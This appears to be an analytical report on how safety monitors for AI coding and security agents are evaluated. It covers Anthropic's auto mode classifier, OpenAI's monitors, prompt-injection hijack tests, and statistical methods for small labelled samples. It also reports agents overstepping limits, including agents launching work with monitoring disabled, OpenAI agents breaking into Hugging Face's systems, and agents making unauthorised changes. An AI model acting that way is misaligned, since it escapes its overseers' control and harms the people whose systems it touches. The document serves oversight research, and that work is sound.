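An operator's miss rate depends on how often bad actions arise from ambiguous requests. If a tenth of the bad actions resembled those that the classifier judged in the independent test, and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 actions, the classifier would miss about 23%. If half did, it would miss about 44%. Neither study estimates that share. The independent test used only one agent model, in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

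*Ajar* (2026), another outside test, compared several defences for agents. Its researchers could test auto mode only inside Claude Code, where the agent sometimes didn't make the requested call. The classifier then had no call to check, so the researchers scored auto mode on fewer calls than the other defences. If an agent tends to avoid the most dangerous calls, the remaining calls are not a fair sample.

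### The evidence for making auto mode the default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, it published new evidence that this was at least as safe as asking users to approve each action. For one study, the company hired 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. The published counts give this breakdown:

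| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements, so it clearly did better than the testers on these commands. Its recall of 89% is less certain. The usual calculation gives an interval of 87% to 91%, but it assumes 1,053 independent commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only 20 and auto mode reliably blocked 18 of them, the interval would be 70% to 97%.

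The testers may also have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, because the code wasn't theirs and no dangerous command would actually run. Anthropic points out that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show how many dangerous commands they would catch, because most prompts are harmless and even a careful user would approve most of them.

The study measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had changed the classifier since March but gave no new false-positive rate in August. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure, because at the March rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about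 a 10% chance of at least one block.

The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that it had let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

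Without the number of sessions, we can't calculate an interval for either rate. If there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. If there were 100 of each, it would be about 6 sessions against 2, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports no human check of the model's grades. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

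The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. To compare harm per session, a reader would need the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

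The August evidence also includes a test on cases that Anthropic never saw. Apollo Research inserted synthetic failures into real coding trajectories, shared some with Anthropic and held others back. Anthropic used the shared cases to improve its classifier. The new version caught about half of the held-back cases that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure pools the shared and held-back cases. If the miss rate on the held-back cases also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%, so pooling probably made little difference. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to cases built to defeat the classifier and is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic.

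### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack an agent. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If all ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, the repeats would add no information, so the effective sample size would be 72 and the upper bound would be about 4%.

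For further attempts at the same 72 scenarios, a bound of 0.4% is reasonable. Users care more about scenarios that nobody has tested, and for those the cautious bound is 4%, provided the 72 fairly represent the ones users will meet. The right bound may be between the two. If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario were 0.3, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 195 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1.5%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes. Testing three models doesn't help either, because all three faced the same scenarios.

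The zero is also weak evidence about what auto mode adds, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attempts and left the monitor almost nothing to catch. With auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If these are the same three models, that is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 independent attempts.

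The same test is more informative about OpenAI's monitor, the automatic review in its coding agent Codex. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded without a monitor and 5.83% succeeded with automatic review. Those rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes out of 720, so the monitor appears to have prevented many attempts from succeeding. OpenAI released a new version of the monitor shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic notes that this could change the results.

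In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans. The evidence published in August covers only Claude Code, so the error rates in the other apps could be higher or lower.

### Reviewing internal agents after the fact

OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor the agents they use internally for research and engineering. These monitors are asynchronous and pass suspicious trajectories on for further review.

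According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real trajectory triggered an alert of the highest severity.

Even if we cautiously assume only 10 million independent trajectories, the absence of such alerts would mean a rate of at most about one in 3 million. This is a bound on how often the monitor raises its most serious alert, not on how often agents do something that serious, since a monitor that missed every serious case would also raise no such alerts. To bound the rate of serious misbehaviour, we would also have to know the monitor's recall, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the false-negative rate with confidence.

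OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. These extra cases show that the monitor finds things employees miss. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that flagging every reported interaction is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The same verification bias affects Anthropic's 52 overeager actions.

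Anthropic's internal monitor flags far more transcripts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper for Apollo Research, collects disclosures from Anthropic and one other company. Apollo has tested monitors for both. According to the figures the paper cites, Anthropic's monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and summaries then reduce these to about 50 that people review.

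That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. Such a small share doesn't by itself mean the filters are failing, because most flags are probably false alarms and the filters may keep the right ones. But they have to discard the rest without losing the few that matter, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human review steps.

For a monitoring system like this, the recall that matters is the product of several rates:

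overall recall = (share monitored) × (share flagged) × (share that reaches a person) × (share the person recognises)

Each rate applies only to the harmful trajectories that the previous step passed on. If the four rates were 99%, 90%, 70% and 80%, the system would catch about half of the harmful trajectories, even though the monitor flagged 90% of those it checked. GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review.

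### What GovAI asks companies to report

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how well either company's system works overall. It makes five recommendations, four of which are for companies to report particular figures. The table lists those four alongside what Pistillo and colleagues found in disclosures up to November 2026.

| Figure GovAI asks for | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
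| Share of model outputs monitored, by type of deployment | Near-complete coverage, but only on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and in "most" of OpenAI's deployment settings |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | No extensive evaluation of the later steps at Anthropic |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No public test of the human reviewers at either company |
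| Time between an attack and its detection | Reviews "almost always" within a week at Anthropic; details of one incident at OpenAI |

In the incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. This shows that detection and prevention need separate measurements, though one incident can't establish a typical delay. In October, OpenAI also disclosed a case in which agents had launched work with monitoring disabled. No test on monitored transcripts could have detected that gap, so monitoring coverage needs its own figure.

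Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole system by planting flaws among agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airport screeners in the United States already face such tests, with images of fictitious weapons added to their X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate detection in normal use.

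GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might really make, because otherwise outsiders can learn little from the second and third figures in the table. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production and found that its miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0%, depending only on how the test cases were produced. Either number would be a real result, but readers could draw opposite conclusions about the monitor if a company reported only one of them.

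Outside assessors who work inside a company could check some of these figures directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes internal monitoring as a practical subject for such assessments, based on a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitors and the agents being monitored. Checking records can also be expensive. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The visit took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

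## How should a small evaluation be designed and reported?

Few evaluators can spend $400,000 checking one set of records, and most have only a few hundred expert labels. How much they can learn from those labels depends largely on what they decide before anyone reads the first run.

### A procedure, in order

Suppose a team has built a monitor to catch a coding agent making changes its user didn't authorise. The team should first write down the claim it hopes to make, for example that the monitor flags at least 80% of runs with unauthorised changes and at most 5% of harmless runs. The claim should name the agent, the kind of work and the period it covers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining in advance what a test measures, partly because the definition limits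 what anyone can claim from the result.

The team also has to say whether the recall it reports is for the test runs or for future failures of the same kind. Keller and colleagues point out that two systems may differ significantly on a fixed set of test questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

The next step is to identify the independent unit, which is usually the run, or the task if the agent attempts each task several times. Operators may still want a false-alarm rate per action, but its interval should reflect the number of runs or tasks.

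Before anyone writes a prompt or trains a probe, the team should sort the tasks into families, such as database work and web forms, and set some whole families aside for the test. The team uses the remaining families to tune the monitor and choose a threshold, then freezes the threshold, the prompt, the model version and a rule for cases where the monitor returns no usable answer.

Two people should then label each test run without seeing the monitor's verdict or each other's labels. They need enough evidence to decide each label, which may include information the monitor isn't given, such as the user's account of what they had authorised. They should record how often they agree before discussing the disputed runs, because the final labels don't show how hard the cases were to judge. If an LLM judge helps to choose or label runs, it should come from a different model family than the agent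 and the monitor.

The last step is to add a control by randomly assigning runs to either an active monitor or a silent one that only records when it would have stepped in. Without this control, the team can't see what the agent would have done if the monitor had not stepped in. Harmful actions go ahead in the silent runs, so those runs belong in an isolated test environment.

The silent runs also make it easier to measure whether interventions help. Suppose the monitor steps in on a quarter of runs and raises their quality scores by one point. The average over all runs rises by only a quarter of a point. The team can instead compare the runs in which the active monitor stepped in with those in which the silent one would have. The two groups were treated the same until that moment, so the comparison is fair and shows the full one-point gain. If scores vary equally in both groups, the team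 needs about a quarter as many runs to detect the effect as it would by comparing all runs.

### Two hundred labels for 2,000 runs

Suppose the team has 2,000 test runs with a silent monitor, and enough money for experts to determine the correct labels for 200 of them. Forty of the runs are failures, though the team doesn't know that. A cheap judge, unrelated to the monitor, flags 200 runs, including 32 of the failures. The monitor catches 28 of those 32 but only 2 of the 8 that the judge missed, so its true recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

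The team could label 200 runs at random, or it could sample more heavily from the runs the judge flagged. In the second case, each labelled run needs a weight:

weight = (runs in the group) / (labelled runs in the group)

| | 200 at random | 100 flagged by the judge and 100 others | All 200 flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each labelled run | 10 | 2 if flagged, 18 if not | 1 |
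| Failures found, on average | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Standard error of the estimated number of failures | 19 | 13 | No estimate |
| Recall on failures the judge flagged | Very rough | Fair | Good |
| Recall on all failures | Very rough | Unstable | No estimate |

The random sample is easy to analyse and represents every kind of failure, but it contains only about four failures. If the monitor catches three of four, the interval for its recall runs from 30% to 95%. The experts would find one failure or none in about 8% of such samples. The sample gives a useful estimate of the false-positive rate because it contains about 196 harmless runs. Ten false alarms would give a rate of 5%, with an interval from 3% to 9%.

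The mixed sample finds four times as many failures, but the raw counts are misleading. Suppose the experts find 16 failures among the 100 flagged runs and none among the others. The unweighted failure rate is 8%, four times the true rate. Suppose also that the monitor raises false alarms on 42 of the 84 harmless runs that the judge flagged and on 1 of the 100 that it passed. Without weights, its false-positive rate is 43 out of 184, or 23%. With weights, it is

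(2 × 42 + 18 × 1) / (2 × 84 + 18 × 100) = 102 / 1,968 = 5.2%

which is the true rate in this example.

Weighting helps less with recall. The monitor would typically catch 14 of the 16 failures, or 88%, and the weighted figure is the same because the experts found no failures among the runs the judge passed. A single failure in that group would have counted as 18. Recall would then have been 56% if the monitor had missed it and 92% if the monitor had caught it.

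In 63% of such samples, the experts find no failures among the 100 unflagged runs. Even then, the 1,800 runs the judge passed could contain about 50 failures, and if the monitor missed all of them, its recall would be about a third. The team should therefore report separately that the monitor caught 14 of the 16 failures the judge flagged (interval 64% to 97%) and that the experts found no failures in 100 of the runs the judge passed, rather than combine these results into one recall figure.

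Using all 200 labels on flagged runs would find the most failures, but the team would learn nothing about the failures the judge misses. A larger budget would help less than one might expect. If experts labelled all 2,000 runs, they would find 40 failures, and 30 catches out of 40 still gives an interval of 60% to 86% for the judge's catch rate on new failures of the same kind.

### What ScopeJudge did well

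*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking monitors for agents that do penetration testing, the authorised search for security holes in a client's systems. It used 30 tasks in which the most direct route to the goal crosses a limit set by the user, such as a host the agent must not touch. Agents built on five models produced the 100 trajectories in the test, which contain 4,897 tool calls. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and the majority verdict became the reference label. By these labels, 7.7% of the calls, or about 377, were violations.

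Eight language models then served as monitors (the paper calls them judges). Each was given five amounts of context, from a general policy alone to the whole transcript.

Much of this design is worth copying. People who knew the work labeled trajectories from several agents. Caldwell and colleagues kept the rate of violations that the tasks naturally produced instead of adding more bad cases. They also measured agreement among the experts by scoring each one against the majority of the other four, which gave an average F1 of 0.78. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR/(P + R). The best monitor, GLM-5.2, reached 0.66, above the lowest-scoring expert's 0.63.

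The effect of giving monitors the user's request is large enough to trust at this sample size. When the monitors had the general policy but not the request, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. With the request added, recall ranged from 60% to 94%.

Finer comparisons are less reliable. For practical use, the paper recommends GLM-5.2 with the history of tool calls, which had 87% recall, or Claude Opus 4.8 with only the policy and the request, which had 94%. It treats roughly 380 violations as enough for stable estimates of recall, but gives no confidence intervals. If the violations were independent, the interval for the 87% would be 83% to 90%. But the violations come from only 30 tasks. If they were spread evenly across tasks and the monitor's verdicts within a task had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 84 independent cases, and the interval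 would be 78% to 93%. The two recommended settings were also chosen from 40 tried on the same data, so their scores are probably slightly too high.

The labels are uncertain too. The experts were unanimous on 88.1% of calls and disagreed on about 583, which is more than the number of violations. Five experts labelled every call, giving 24,485 verdicts. With three experts per call, the same number of verdicts could have covered about 165 trajectories, but more of the labels would have been doubtful.

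Caldwell and colleagues state that two of the monitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, also produced some of the trajectories, and they call the overlap a small fraction. A monitor was scoring its own trajectory in 40 of the 800 pairings, or 5%, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 27 of 100. Five of the eight monitors share a model family with one of the agents. GLM-5.2 doesn't, so its lead would be partly an artefact if the others were lenient towards their own families. Because the dataset is public, anyone can check this by rescoring each monitor without its own family's trajectories.

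These 100 trajectories can't show how the monitors would perform on other kinds of work, however they are analyzed. They also can't show what happens after a block, because the monitors judged recorded runs and never blocked an action. The tasks were designed to tempt agents into violations, so violations should be rarer in ordinary use. If only 1% of calls were violations, GLM-5.2's precision would fall from 50% to about 11%, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

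### Checklists that already exist

Fiedler, whose May 2026 paper showed how a correction for a judge's errors can mislead, ends with seven rules for reporting results that rest on an LLM judge:

1. State what quantity the study estimates, and whether the figure is the judge's raw verdict or a corrected one.
2. Keep the scoring of one model separate from the comparison of two, which needs stronger assumptions.
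3. Say how large the calibration set is and whether several models share it. Sharing needs a justification.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of chance they cover.
5. Report the judge's accuracy on each kind of case, and Youden's J, with intervals.
6. When comparing models, report how much J differs between them, with an interval.
7. If these checks look bad, weaken the claim.

Passing the checks doesn't guarantee a sound result. On a set of mathematics questions, two models differed in true accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. A correction with shared calibration still put one model 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3 to 16 that excluded the true difference. In a test of a monitor, a close equivalent of the sixth rule is to check whether the judge is as accurate on runs the monitor flagged as on runs it passed.

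Medicine has used such lists for longer. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Most of them also apply to monitors, because a monitor is similar enough to a diagnostic test.

| STARD 2015 asks for | For a monitor, this means |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | Blocking actions or reviewing runs later, and for which agent |
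| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | How the evaluator found the runs, especially the bad ones |
| Cut-offs, with those set in advance marked | The threshold, and when the team fixed it |
| Whether assessors knew the test result | Whether labellers saw the monitor's verdict |
| Handling of missing and indeterminate results | What the evaluator did with refusals and unusable answers |
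| Planned sample size and the reason for it | Planned numbers of tasks and failures |
| A table of test results against the reference | Flagged and unflagged counts for bad and harmless cases |
| Severity of disease among patients | How serious and how obvious the failures were |
| Registration and access to the protocol | A dated plan that others can read |

The table of counts may be the most useful item, since readers can recalculate every rate and interval from it. STARD has no item for repeated steps from one run or for a judge related to the model it grades, so evaluators of monitors have to add items for both.

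NIST's guidance is newer and less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft. It leaves tests of agents largely to other documents, but two of its practices apply directly to monitors: checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and recording each change made to a test while refining it, with the reason and the effect on the results. Such a record would let readers see how many prompts or thresholds a team had tried. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, includes validating monitors among ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

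Researchers don't always follow a published checklist. After the first version of the STARD checklist appeared in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more items on average, according to evaluations that Bossuyt and colleagues cite. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles from 2015 and 2019 in a radiology journal. Fewer than a fifth gave the table of counts or explained their sample size, and only one mentioned a registration.

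### What a pilot can leave out

These requirements could stop useful week-long pilot studies, because two labellers, held-out task families and a silent control all cost money, and many ideas don't yet justify the expense. Researchers should instead use a pilot to find out whether the monitor runs at all, whether it detects anything, how long labelling takes and how often people disagree about the labels.

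A pilot also helps to plan a larger study, though only roughly. If the pilot finds 2 failures in 100 runs, collecting 50 failures should take about 2,500 runs, but the interval around that failure rate means the number needed could be anywhere from about 700 to 9,000.

A pilot evaluation can skip most of the demanding steps if its report makes no claim about how the monitor would perform in deployment. The report still needs accurate counts, the source of the labels and the number of options tried, which take almost no effort to include. A claim about deployment requires the whole procedure, because someone may rely on the monitor in place of another safeguard.

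### A one-page template

| Item | In a pilot | In a deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the pilot was meant to find out | The claim written before the test, with the agent, tasks and period |
| Monitor | Model, prompt, context and threshold | The same, with the date the team froze them |
| Cases | Numbers of tasks, runs and steps, and how the team chose them | The same, with the held-out families and evidence that they resemble real traffic |
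| Labels | Who or what supplied them | Two people who hadn't seen the monitor's verdict, and their agreement before discussion |
| Overlap | Any model family shared by agent, monitor and judge | The same, with results after removing the overlapping cases |
| Results | Flagged and unflagged counts for bad and harmless cases | The same, with any weights and with intervals based on independent units |
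| Unusable answers | How many, and how the team scored them | The same, with what the deployed system would do |
| Choices | Number of prompts, layers and thresholds tried | Any analysis chosen after seeing the test results, marked as exploratory |
| Alarms | Optional | Expected number per day, and the share that would be right at the real base rate |
| Effect of acting | Optional | Comparison with a silent monitor |
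| Limits | What the pilot didn't test | Kinds of failure and traffic the claim doesn't cover |

Many readers will see only the headline result, so its wording matters as much as the template. The first pair below uses the invented labelling budget, the second uses ScopeJudge, and the third uses Khan and Khan's study of a probe that guides an agent's reasoning.

| Overclaim | What the data allow |
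|---|---|
| The monitor has a recall of 88%. | The monitor caught 14 of 16 failures that a separate judge had flagged (95% interval 64% to 97%). Experts found no failures in 100 of the 1,800 runs the judge passed, but about 50 could remain there, so recall on all failures is unknown. |
| GLM-5.2 catches 87% of agents' scope violations. | In 100 runs of 30 security tasks designed to tempt agents, GLM-5.2 flagged 87% of the calls that most of five experts considered violations. |
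| The probe improves agents' work by 0.47 standard deviations. | On six tasks, the model that did the work rated it 0.47 standard deviations higher on average when the probe was in use (95% interval −0.6 to 1.5), so the probe could help or harm. |
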